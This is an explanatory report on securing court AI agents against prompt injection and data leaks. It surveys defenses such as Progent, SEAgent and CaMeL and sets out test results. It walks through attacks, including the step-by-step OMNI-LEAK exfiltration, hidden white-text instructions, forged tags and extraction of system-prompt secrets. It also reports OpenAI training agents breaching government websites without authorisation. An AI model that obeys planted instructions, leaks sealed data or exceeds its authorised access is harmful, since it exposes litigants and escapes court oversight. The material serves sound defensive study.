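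Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious functions whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate functions.

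These results came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer was not overwhelmed. But the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and a clerk who approves everything would be closer to the automatic setting.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written rules are prone to error and that planted text may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step guards against loosened rules if the approver is careful, but writing rules automatically does not fully solve the problem of errors. Wang and colleagues cite a different system, AgentSpec, whose language model missed nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions.

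Progent also cannot stop a hidden sentence from slanting a summary, because it controls tool calls. It does not cover agents that operate software through a graphical interface. Shi and colleagues also excluded two travel tasks in which false information steered the agent to a different hotel, arguing that a person could not have spotted the deception either. Courts cannot ignore this problem, because parties regularly give them false information.

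### When a summary changes the rules

A long task can undermine rules like Progent's. When a conversation nears its context limit, many agents use a model to summarize the earlier part, then continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

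Progent derives its rules from the user's message. Fei and colleagues had a simulated user give the agent a landlord's account number and ask what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while rules derived from the user's own words never allowed it. When a stronger model wrote the rules from the summary, they still allowed the payment in 59% of cases.

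The summarizing models usually flagged planted commands as suspicious, but they copied the false account number, which had no instruction attached, as an ordinary fact. In a court, a clerk might tell an agent to serve papers at the address on record, and a party's letter might give a different address. If the summary listed both, the new rules could permit service at either one.

Progent's own integrations write the initial rules once per session, but Fei and colleagues had Progent write new rules for each request. They did this because the agent finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions when the rules were fixed at the start, compared with 41 of 60 when the rules changed with each request. A court agent that handles one short task at a time could avoid most of this problem by starting a new session for each task.

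For longer sessions, Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's exact messages separate from the summary. When each message arrives, software attaches a cryptographic tag that reveals any later change. The rule-writing model receives only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked runs, 7 attacks succeeded without this protection and none with it. When the summary was labeled as tool output in addition to this protection, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 27 when the session was not summarized. The protection is still limited, because if the clerk writes "use the address in the letter", the letter determines the address.

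### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs cannot waive. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent system applies this to AI agents. It labels each agent, function and document store according to how trustworthy, private or sensitive it is, then records how information moves between them during a task. One rule blocks any request from an untrusted agent to use a sensitive function, even if a trusted agent passed the request on. In the household example, the rule stopped the search agent from opening the door through the lock agent.

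No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent, whereas 39.1% succeeded on AgentDojo without protection. There is less evidence on confused deputies, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and relied on a case study.

The protection made some tasks less reliable. In a test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% on tasks with two functions. It rose from 76% to 78% on tasks with one function and from 67% to 78% on tasks with three or more, but the overall average fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. Single-function tasks took about 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. In a separate test, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of legitimate tasks with three or more functions and none of the simpler ones.

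SEAgent's standard rules would fit a court badly. One rule blocks important changes that follow from unchecked outside material, which includes almost every petition, so an agent that had read a petition could not then enter it on the docket. The court could set SEAgent to request a clerk's approval instead of blocking the action, much like the approval queue for proposed entries. The court would also need to remove SEAgent's option to always allow a pattern, or the agent's access would start to widen again.

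SEAgent's labels are fixed while the system runs, so a file that a judge seals during a task would keep its old label. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it. Progent's default is safer for a court because, if someone forgot to write a rule, the agent would stop working rather than expose a record.

Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to. Their tests therefore do not measure how well SEAgent would contain an agent that finds an employee's password and uses it to finish a task.

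### Misuse of access that the court rightly granted

Permissions control which records and functions an agent can use, but not why it uses them. A clerk with access to 120 cases could ask the agent about a neighbor's divorce for personal reasons if it is one of those cases. Limiting each credential to the clerk's assigned task would make this harder, but would not prevent it if the clerk is also assigned work on the divorce.

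False information can misdirect an honest clerk's agent too, as Choi and colleagues showed with forged emails. Suppose the clerk in the eviction case asks the agent to update the calendar, and the landlord has filed a forged note saying that the tenant agreed to leave. The agent has permission to read the note and cancel the hearing, so an access check would allow both, and the forgery would go undetected unless someone asked the tenant.

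## How does case data leak through an agent?

An agent makes it easier for case data to reach people who have no right to it, because it copies text as it works, from the case file into the model's context and then into answers, saved notes, logs and messages to other agents. The case-management system may protect the original record well but have no control over the copies.

Some of these leaks have occurred in commercial AI products or in experiments, and the rest are warnings based on how agents work. None of the known thefts of court data described here came through a court's own agent.

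### Copies held by suppliers and in logs

A clerk who needs a summary of a psychologist's report from a sealed custody case might paste the report into a public chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot then has a copy, and anyone who can open the clerk's account can read it. How long the company keeps the report depends on terms the court never negotiated. If the clerk used a personal phone, the court's logs have no record of the disclosure, and the main trace is the chatbot conversation.

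A tool that the court has approved can also leave copies of case data outside the court. When a supplier runs the model, the court's software sends the supplier the whole context with every request. The supplier may keep those requests for a while to investigate faults or misuse, and its support staff could then read parts of a sealed file. The supplier's access records might show who had read them, but the court can inspect those records only if its contract allows it.

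The court's audit log, which records what an agent read, decided and did, can also leak case data. If it stores the full text of every document the agent reads, system administrators can open sealed material there, and a judge who later seals a report may not know that the log still contains it. The log could instead store each document's number and version, so that a reviewer would have to get the text from the case-management system and pass its usual checks. The agent's answers would still need protection, because the court has to keep them and they may quote sealed text.

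### One case in another case's answer

A judge might work on two custody cases in one session with a drafting assistant. If the first family's file is still in the model's context when the judge asks for a draft order in the second case, the draft may mention the first mother's diagnosis. If the judge misses it, the second family and its lawyers will read it. The signed order permanently records the diagnosis, but it looks like an ordinary factual mistake, and only someone who knows the first case would recognize it as a leak.

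An agent's saved memory can carry data from one case into another, even weeks later and for a different user. An agent might save a witness's new address while arranging a hearing, then give it to a clerk who asks about the same person in an unrelated case. The saved note remains available as evidence, but an investigator may not be able to tell which case the address came from unless the agent recorded the source.

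Agents that work on the same job pass data to one another. An intake agent might forward a whole petition to a scheduling agent that needs only the dates when the lawyers are free. Anyone who uses or maintains the scheduling agent may then have access to the petition. The court can trace what was forwarded if it keeps the agents' messages, but it then has to protect those messages too.

### Instructions that send data out

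An attacker can steal data by planting an instruction in a document if the agent that reads the document can also open private records and send text out. The agent could email the data, or it could build a web link with the data in its address. When the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists two cases in which planted text made commercial AI products leak private data. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, led Slack's AI to leak data from a victim's private channels through a link. In 2025, a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues on GitHub, and an instruction planted in one of them made the assistant publish data from the developer's private code.

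In a court, whoever filed the document, or an accomplice, would gain access. The court's network logs might record the email or web request, but the clerk who asked the question could still see a normal answer.

### A leak that passes every permission check

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested whether such an attack works when permissions are set correctly. They built a system in which an orchestrator agent divided a user's request and delegated the parts to a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users with the right to see it, so an attacker who asked for the numbers directly would not get them.

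The attack therefore waited for someone else to ask a question:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in a text field of the public table.
2. An employee with access to the private table asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text and fetches all the Social Security numbers, which this employee is allowed to see.
4. It tells the orchestrator to send the numbers to a given address, supposedly for a security audit.
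5. The orchestrator passes this on, and the email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

A litigant could try the same thing by filing a public document and waiting for a senior clerk with access to sealed records to ask the court's agent about it. Limiting the agent's access to the data each task needs would help, because a question about Mark's department can be answered from the public table alone.

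Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one that used the exact layout of the database and one that did not. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

When the attacker did not know the database's layout, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers in about one run in 7 to 9, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them in about one run in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 in about one in 34 to 56. Knowing the layout helped the attacker somewhat. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked the numbers in one of 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

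Even a rare leak can matter in a busy office. Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak rate of one in 500 questions could expose a 100-person company's data within five days, which implies that each person asks one question a day. The calculation also assumes that these questions keep bringing the planted text into the agent's context, whereas many questions in a court would never involve the attacker's filing. Database size made little difference to the results, but the largest database had only 100 rows per table, so this is weak evidence about a national store of court documents.

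Whether a system leaks data seems to depend most on the agent that reads the untrusted text. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini carried out the tasks, the system leaked in roughly one in 16 to one in 6 runs. The smaller model paraphrased the planted instruction, and the paraphrase no longer looked suspicious to the stronger model. A court that used a cheap model to read filings and a better one to supervise it could have the same problem.

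The one sign of the attacks that a user might notice was a drop in accuracy. With planted text in the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered about 65% of the harmless questions correctly, down from 92% without it. A sudden run of wrong answers may therefore be a reason to check what the agent has been reading.

### Secrets in a model's instructions

Developers sometimes put confidential material in the system prompt and tell the model to keep it secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested this defense in an audit called Nevan, which covered 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one connection. Each model received a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even in a poem, a translation or a riddle. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade the model to repeat the code exactly.

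It succeeded with 296 models, or 82% of the list. Another 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test, so the success rate among testable models was 86%. The remaining 50 did not reveal the code, though a different technique might still work on them.

Asking in another language often worked, and 170 of the 300 successes involved a language other than English, most often French. The team also got the code from four newer models. The attacks needed little human labor, since the agent obtained the code from 59 of the models while running unattended for about five and a half hours.

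These figures are not comparable with the rates from OMNI-LEAK. In Nevan, a model failed if it revealed the code once, however many attempts that took. The code was a random string, and a model might be less likely to reveal a medical record. The attacker typed requests directly to the model, with no planted documents and no tools, so the results are more relevant to a chatbot that the public or any employee can question than to an agent that reads a hostile filing.

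Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt and to enforce important rules in ordinary code. For a court, these secrets include database passwords and, less obviously, instructions such as "never mention that the witness in case 114 is an informant". That instruction puts the witness's role as an informant into the context of every conversation, including those with people who had never heard of case 114.

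### Court breaches and AI's part in them

Hackers stole data from Arizona's courts in September 2026, apparently after an employee clicked a malicious link in an email. Greig (2026), in *Arizona courts say hackers stole info on more than 1.3 million people*, reports that they copied backup files with names, Social Security numbers and case numbers from a program that collects unpaid fines and fees. They also took more than 150,000 reports by a board that reviews foster care, including reports on 8,000 children now in care. Associated Press' *Personal information for over 1 million people stolen in a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the stolen data also included nearly 30,000 orders of protection, and that the court's staff stopped the attack about two hours after spotting it.

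Neither account attributes any part of the theft to AI. The state's chief justice at first blamed criminal hackers "or their bots", as quoted in Greig's *Arizona Supreme Court says hackers stole residents’ personal data* (2026), but a bot can be any automated program, so the remark is not evidence of AI. The theft is still relevant to agents because the hackers took backup copies, and a search index or an agent's log would be another copy of the data.

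Police say a Sydney man accessed almost 9,000 sensitive documents, including violence orders and details of minors, through the New South Wales online court registry in early 2025. Prosecutors allege that he had ChatGPT write scripts to download them in bulk, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer suggested that prosecutors must prove he knew he lacked authorization. On the prosecution's account, a person outside the court used the chatbot to write code, and no court agent was involved.

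Prosecutors also want to use the man's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. A clerk who pastes a sealed report into a chatbot may likewise create a record that others later read.

The US federal courts disclosed an apparent compromise of their electronic filing system in January 2021 and announced in August 2025 that attacks on it had escalated. Neither announcement mentioned AI. In July 2026, the courts service in Victoria, Australia, confirmed a breach at Bendigo Law Courts that may have exposed almost 30,000 lines of data. Hollingworth's *Court Services Victoria confirms data breach at Bendigo Law Courts* (2026) attributes the breach to a prominent hacker.

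An AI agent has entered a justice agency's website without permission, but the agency was not a court and the agent did not work for it. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI models in training breached several Australian government sites in June 2026, including that of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR). The bureau is a research agency that uses information from the justice system (BOCSAR, *How we work*). Smalley and Greig do not report what the models reached there. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breaches and for its handling of them.

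A few days later the state disclosed another OpenAI breach, of a parks service application with data on fires. According to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026), investigators had found no unauthorized access to personal information in this breach.

### What a closed network stops

A closed network keeps the model, the case data and the staff's computers on systems with no connection to the internet. It protects against only some leaks, as do masking and clearing the agent's memory.

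| Leak route | Closed network | Names masked first | Memory cleared after each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting into a public chatbot | Prevents it on court computers, but not on personal phones | Helps if staff paste the masked version | No effect |
| Supplier's copies | Prevents them if the court runs the model itself | Removes names from the copies | No effect |
| The court's own logs | Keeps outsiders away, but not staff | Removes names if the log stores masked text | No effect unless it covers the logs |
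| Two cases in one session | No effect | Hides names, but not facts | Helps only if each case has its own session |
| Notes kept across cases | No effect | Hides names, but not facts | Prevents it once the case is over |
| Messages between agents | No effect inside the court | Hides names, but not facts | Removes saved messages only |
| A planted instruction to send data out | Blocks outside addresses, but not official notices | Removes names from what the attacker gets | No effect |

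A closed network cannot stop leaks between users or cases inside it. For example, a family clerk and a civil clerk may use the same network, which holds both a sealed adoption file and a public eviction case. If the model puts a passage from the adoption file into an answer for the civil clerk, no data leaves the network, so a system that monitors only the network's outer boundary would neither block nor record the answer.

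Naik and colleagues tested a leak of this kind by removing the email agent and changing the planted text to an instruction for the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never emailed the numbers, leaked them this way in about one run in 78 on the smallest database and one in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. The researchers suspect that safety training had trained it to avoid suspicious email addresses in particular. A court agent could make the same mistake by copying a protected address into a public docket entry, which the court would then publish on its website.

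A court also cannot close its network completely, because it has to receive filings and send notices. A hidden instruction in the landlord's petition could lead the agent to include the tenant's new address in the notice of hearing, which the mail system would deliver like any other. To prevent this, the court could generate notices from a fixed template, with ordinary code filling in the date and place of the hearing and taking the recipients from the docket.

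A court that runs the model on its own servers may be limited to a small open model, which can be easier to manipulate.

### Blocking outbound connections

A court can stay online and still restrict its agent to an allowlist of addresses. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI took a similar approach after its models' breaches, removing live internet access from its training and testing environments and giving the models stored copies of web pages instead. A court agent could likewise do its legal research from a copy of the statutes and case law that the court updates every night.

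The restriction has to cover everything that acts on the agent's output. If the agent writes a link containing sealed data, its own software may be unable to open the link, but a clerk's web browser still can. The court's software could remove links from answers or show only those that lead to the court's own records. Data can also leave through an approved address if outsiders use the same service. For example, if the allowlist includes a public file-sharing site, a planted instruction could make the agent upload a file to the attacker's account there.

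### Masking names before the model reads them

Masking software replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with labels such as "Person A" before the text reaches the model. The court keeps the key to these labels and restores the names in the finished draft. Masking limits the harm from most leaks, including unforeseen ones, because the leaked text contains less that identifies people. The software must run inside the court because it reads the original text.

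Removing names does not make a case anonymous. Suppose a judgment about a road accident says that the injured woman was a nurse, born in 1981, from a town with 6,000 adults. If one adult in 60 was born in that year, about 100 people fit. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, about two remain, and a local news report about the accident could identify her. An agent with web access could run such a search in minutes, for thousands of judgments. Software that looks only for names and numbers would leave these details in place.

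More masking would remove more of the facts the court needs. A judge in a disability case needs the diagnosis and the job, and a clerk serving papers needs the address. Masking also makes some checks harder. If the software gives two spellings of one witness's name different labels, the model may treat them as two people. Courts can therefore use heavy masking for research or statistics, but they need lighter masking and stricter limits on access for work on a live case.

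### Clearing memory after each case

Clearing an agent's saved notes when a case ends would stop the agent from using them in later cases, but it gives no protection while the case is open, and a lawsuit can last for years. Clearing memory after each task, as Shenzhen's guidelines recommend, is safer. The agent would start with an empty memory when one clerk arranges a hearing and again when another later handles the appeal, so it would have to look up the current record each time. That takes longer, but it keeps the agent from relying on an old note.

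Deleting the notes may not delete everything derived from them. The software may also keep the conversation history, a summary written when the context filled up, or search entries made from the agent's drafts. A court should ask its supplier to list all of these and state when each is deleted.

The court can also test whether the agent keeps cases separate. Staff could add an invented witness with an unusual name to a copy of a closed case, let the agent work on it, and clear the agent's memory. They would then ask the agent about the witness from a different case and under a different login. If the agent gives the name, some data from the first case survived the clearing. If it does not, the name may still be in a log or a supplier's copy, so staff would have to search those too.

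## Which defenses stop a hidden instruction, and which only lower the odds?

Developers can stop a hidden instruction from triggering actions the user did not request if they set the permitted actions before the model reads the document. They cannot yet guarantee a fair summary, because the model has to read the document, including the hidden instruction, to summarize it. Detectors, warnings to the model and special training lower the odds of both kinds of harm, but a persistent attacker can usually get past them.

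### Preparing the file for the model

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) recommended in June 2026 that courts control both what a model reads and what it sends back. In the eviction example, the landlord's petition contains a sentence in white text telling any AI to leave out the tenant's payments. Under the CNJ's approach, defense against that sentence begins before the model receives any text.

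The court's software first extracts the text and records how each passage looks on the page, including its font size, color, contrast with the background, position and layer. Ordinary extraction discards most of these details, but with them the software can detect that the landlord's sentence is white text on a white background.

The software then separates the text a reader would normally see from anything suspicious, such as tiny letters, hidden layers, comments or words outside the page area. The model works mainly from the visible text, so it does not receive the landlord's sentence. Because this check does not depend on what the hidden text means, it could also set aside the 400 words that a lawyer hid in a filing at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, much of which read like ordinary advocacy.

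CNJ advises courts not to delete suspicious text silently. The software should keep the passage, record where it was and why it looked suspicious, and let a person review it. *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the state court of Acre (TJAC), reproduces guidance in which an advisory center of the Minas Gerais courts suggested filters that remove hidden text and metadata. Removal protects the model equally well, but it also destroys the evidence against the landlord unless the court keeps the original file. It would also be hard to notice if the software had removed a harmless footnote in pale gray type.

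The council would prefer a separate system to do this work before the AI tool gets the file. A court could then change models without rebuilding the protection, and a tool that never receives the raw PDF cannot extract the hidden text by itself.

Formatting checks would still miss the remapped letters in Liu and Ming's tests, which look normal in color and size, unless the software also compared the stored text with an image of the page. An instruction in ordinary black type would also get past these checks and reach the model, because it isn't hidden from readers.

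For this reason, the software also wraps the remaining text and marks it as untrusted data. It labels each passage with its document and page, and the developer tells the model to analyze the wrapped text without following any instructions in it.

### Checking the answer

CNJ also recommends setting the answer's format in advance. A summary would have fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties. Readers can notice an empty field more easily than an omission from a fluent paragraph.

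Each important claim should point to the document, page or passage that supports it. If the model repeated something from the landlord's hidden text, no visible passage would support it, and a person or a program could notice the gap. The council acknowledges that these references do not eliminate manipulation. They work better against invented statements than against omissions, because an omission leaves no reference to check.

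The last step is an output filter, ordinary code that checks the answer before the user sees it. It blocks or flags passwords, sealed information and parts of the tool's internal instructions. It can also look for language that does not fit the tool's purpose. For example, a summarizer should not rule on claims, so the filter could flag "julgo procedente", the words a Brazilian judge uses to grant one. But a summary of an appeal might properly quote those words from the lower court's judgment, so flagging them is safer than blocking them automatically.

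The council says output filters work better against leaks than against slanted summaries, because a filter needs a definition of what is forbidden. A court can give the filter a list of sealed case numbers, but it cannot list every way of playing down the tenant's payments. For example, nothing in the sentence "The landlord claims three months' rent and has attached a ledger" would trigger the filter, although the sentence omits those payments.

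Test results support the first half of this argument. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense setups by an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, based on how the system responded. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while output filtering allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all the secrets placed in their instructions.

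Court secrets may be harder to filter than planted ones. A filter given an informant's name can block that name, but it may miss a description such as "the defendant's former cellmate, who spoke to the police".

### Warning the model

A judge whose court has no such system can still paste a warning into the AI tool at the start of a session. The federal regional court TRF5 wrote a long one, which an advisory center of Acre's state court endorsed in July 2026. The warning tells the model to take orders only from the user's direct messages and to treat everything in the case file as inert data. The user can put tags around each filing to show who wrote it. If the model finds a serious sign of manipulation, it should withhold the draft until the user confirms that it may continue.

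The protocol costs nothing and needs no technical staff. TJAC acknowledges that it will produce false alarms and miss some attacks, that sophisticated attackers may get around it, and that smaller or older models may follow it less well.

The protocol's wording seems likely to cause some false alarms. It lists "decida pela procedência" (decide in the claimant's favor) as a warning sign and treats instructions to reach a particular result as serious, but nearly every petition asks for a particular result. A capable model may recognize that the petition is addressing the judge, but prompt injection succeeds when a model fails to make that distinction. A motion complaining about an opponent's hidden command could also trigger a false alarm by quoting it.

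The shorter warning from Minas Gerais makes a false alarm more dangerous. Under that warning, a model that finds an injection must draft a section fining the responsible party the legal maximum. A false alarm would therefore put an unfounded accusation and the maximum fine into the judge's draft.

An attacker can also imitate the tags. The landlord could write a closing tag into the petition and follow it with a sentence that appears to come from the judge. Since the protocol is public, he could include the exact phrase that switches it off.

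An unpredictable code in each tag would make the tags harder to forge. Choi and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding six random characters to the names of data fields. This cut the success rate of forgeries in JSON from roughly a third or more of tests to no more than 3.0%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little for most of the six models but fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

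### The arithmetic of detectors

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hidden instructions and wrongly flags 1% of honest filings. Both rates are invented.

A hidden instruction has a 5% chance of getting past this detector. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that the detector catches them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a lawyer copies the same sentence in white text into 20 petitions, the detector will probably catch all of them or none. Twenty different wordings would be closer to the independent attempts that the calculation assumes. An attacker who can buy the same detector would do better to test wordings on it first and file one that passes. The 95% figure would then be a poor measure of how well the court is protected.

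False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose a court receives a million filings and 40 of them are hostile. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice found hidden commands in 40 filings, but the million is invented. Suppose also that a detector catches 38 of the 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,960 honest filings, or about 10,000. Only one alert in 264 is then real, and a clerk who spent two minutes on each alert would need about 335 hours to review them all.

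A perfect detection rate would add only two true alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alerts alongside the 38 true ones. A clerk could review all of them in less than five hours.

Courts may find it hard to get the false alarm rate that low. A rule that flags all invisible text would flag many searchable scans. The software could reduce these alerts by checking whether the invisible words match the image, but poor scans would still cause mismatches.

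A second detector can help if it works differently from the first. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that an attacker has to evade separately. If two detectors each caught 95% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in 400 would get past both. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would then have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the court investigated every alert from either detector, it would have to check almost 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

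Real detectors can perform much worse than the invented one. Choi and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, which screens text before a model reads it. It flagged 326 of 935 planted commands (35%) and none of 108 forgeries of trusted data. The forgeries contained no phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they did not resemble what the detector was trained to find.

### Attacks designed around the defense

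Developers often test a defense on a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defense and look for a way past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses, most of them meant to stop prompt injection. They used programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the best ones, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

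The attacks got past all 12 defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the defenses resemble the warnings Brazilian judges can paste into their tools. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so the model does not lose track of it. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first. For example, hidden text in a petition might state that court policy requires updating the tenant's address before preparing any summary.

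Training a model to resist planted commands worked no better. Old attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks also succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four detectors.

A more elaborate defense, MELON, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request to summarize the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the material probably caused it. Nasr and colleagues defeated this with text telling the AI to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarizing. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked, and 76% when they did not.

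These figures do not predict how often a litigant would succeed. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and some of their programs could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a litigant may never find out what the court's AI did with a petition. However, the contestants had limited information and still beat every defense they faced. As a group, they succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

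The weaker defenses are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the known court cases mostly involve instructions hidden in white or tiny text. A court should use a detector to catch careless attackers, but assume that a careful one will get through.

Newer models follow planted commands less often. In tests that Choi and colleagues published in 2026, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of 935 existing planted commands with no added defense. Those attacks were old, so the objection to the earlier near-zero rates applies here too. Dziemian and colleagues' contest is better evidence because people could adapt their attacks, and attacks on the strongest model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

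CNJ drew a similar conclusion from this kind of research. It recommends adaptive tests that use altered petitions, images and document stores, and warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security.

### Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction and to limit the consequences. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose as a guiding rule that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so their designs give up some flexibility.

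In the most restrictive design, the model matches each request to one of a few approved actions and never sees the results. A court's public help service could offer links to a fee schedule, a hearing list and a form for changing an address. A person could trick the model into choosing the wrong link, but none of the links would let it change a case.

An agent can do more if it plans before it reads. It receives the clerk's request, writes a list of tool calls, and only then opens the documents. A sentence planted in a document cannot add a call to the list, though it can still affect the content of a permitted call. For example, if the plan is to read a motion and email a summary to the judge, the sentence can change the summary but not the recipient.

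In some designs, a trusted model plans the work and can use tools but never reads filings, which go to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as "address 1". The trusted model can order a notice sent to "address 1" without seeing the text, so an instruction hidden in the address field cannot reach it.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes this further. The trusted model writes a short program for the task, and the system tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs, which is called data-flow tracking. An address from the landlord's letter would keep a label showing its origin. A rule could then allow the agent to use that address for notices to the landlord but not to the tenant. In its strict form, CaMeL also tracks indirect influence, such as when the agent chooses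 Monday for a hearing because a letter describes the case as urgent, even though the word "Monday" is not in the letter.

Meta's "Rule of Two", from 2025, is simpler to apply. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. A summarizer could read hostile filings and sealed records if it had no way to send anything out or alter the docket.

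The rule is a useful first check but does not guarantee safety. An agent that reads filings and changes the hearing calendar has only two of the properties, unless the court counts the calendar as a sensitive system. A sentence hidden in a filing could still make the agent cancel a hearing.

### What the safer designs cost

Choi and colleagues compared several defenses on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, all using GPT-5.2. Planted commands hardly ever worked in any setup, so forged data was the harder test.

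| Defense | How it works | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A detector screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Another model checks whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans before it reads | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Field names carry an unpredictable code | 28.7% |
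| CaMeL without data rules | Separate models plan and read | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds data-flow tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Planning first helped only a little, because the agent followed its original plan with false data. AlignmentCheck similarly approved 94 of the 108 forgeries because the agent still appeared to be doing what the user had asked. It sent the remaining 14 to a person for review but gave the correct reason for only one, so it could have misled the reviewer about the other 13.

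The normal version of CaMeL should have done better, but its software lost the origin labels when the quarantined model extracted values from a document. Choi and colleagues reported this to the developers as a bug. A court that buys a well-designed system therefore still needs to test the finished software.

Only strict CaMeL stopped every forgery, but the agent completed just 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% undefended. In an office with 100 similar tasks, staff would have about 50 more to finish themselves. The agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks with random labels and 81.4% with Progent, but each of these defenses let through more than a fifth of the forgeries.

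Qu and colleagues explain why this trade-off is hard to avoid. An agent that must plan without seeing the documents cannot adjust its plan to what they contain. Someone also has to write data rules for every new tool. A court agent with one narrow job might lose less than the general office agent in the test, because it needs fewer tools and follows a known procedure, but nobody has measured this.

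### A summarizer for eviction cases

A court could build a safer summarizer by having the model read each document separately. In the eviction case, it would work like this:

1. The preparation system splits the file into documents and sets aside suspicious text.
2. A quarantined model reads one document at a time, with no tools and no access to the others.
3. For each document, it fills in fixed fields, such as the rent claimed and the payments recorded, with page numbers.
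4. Ordinary code checks every amount against the visible text on the cited page.
5. The code places the results in a table for the judge.

The model that reads the ledger never receives the landlord's petition, so the table will show a claim for three months' rent next to payments for two of those months even if the preparation system misses the hidden sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design map-reduce, after a method for dividing up large computing jobs.

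But the landlord also supplied the ledger and could hide an instruction in it. The model might then leave out a payment. Every amount still in the table would have a correct page number, so step 4 would not detect the omission.

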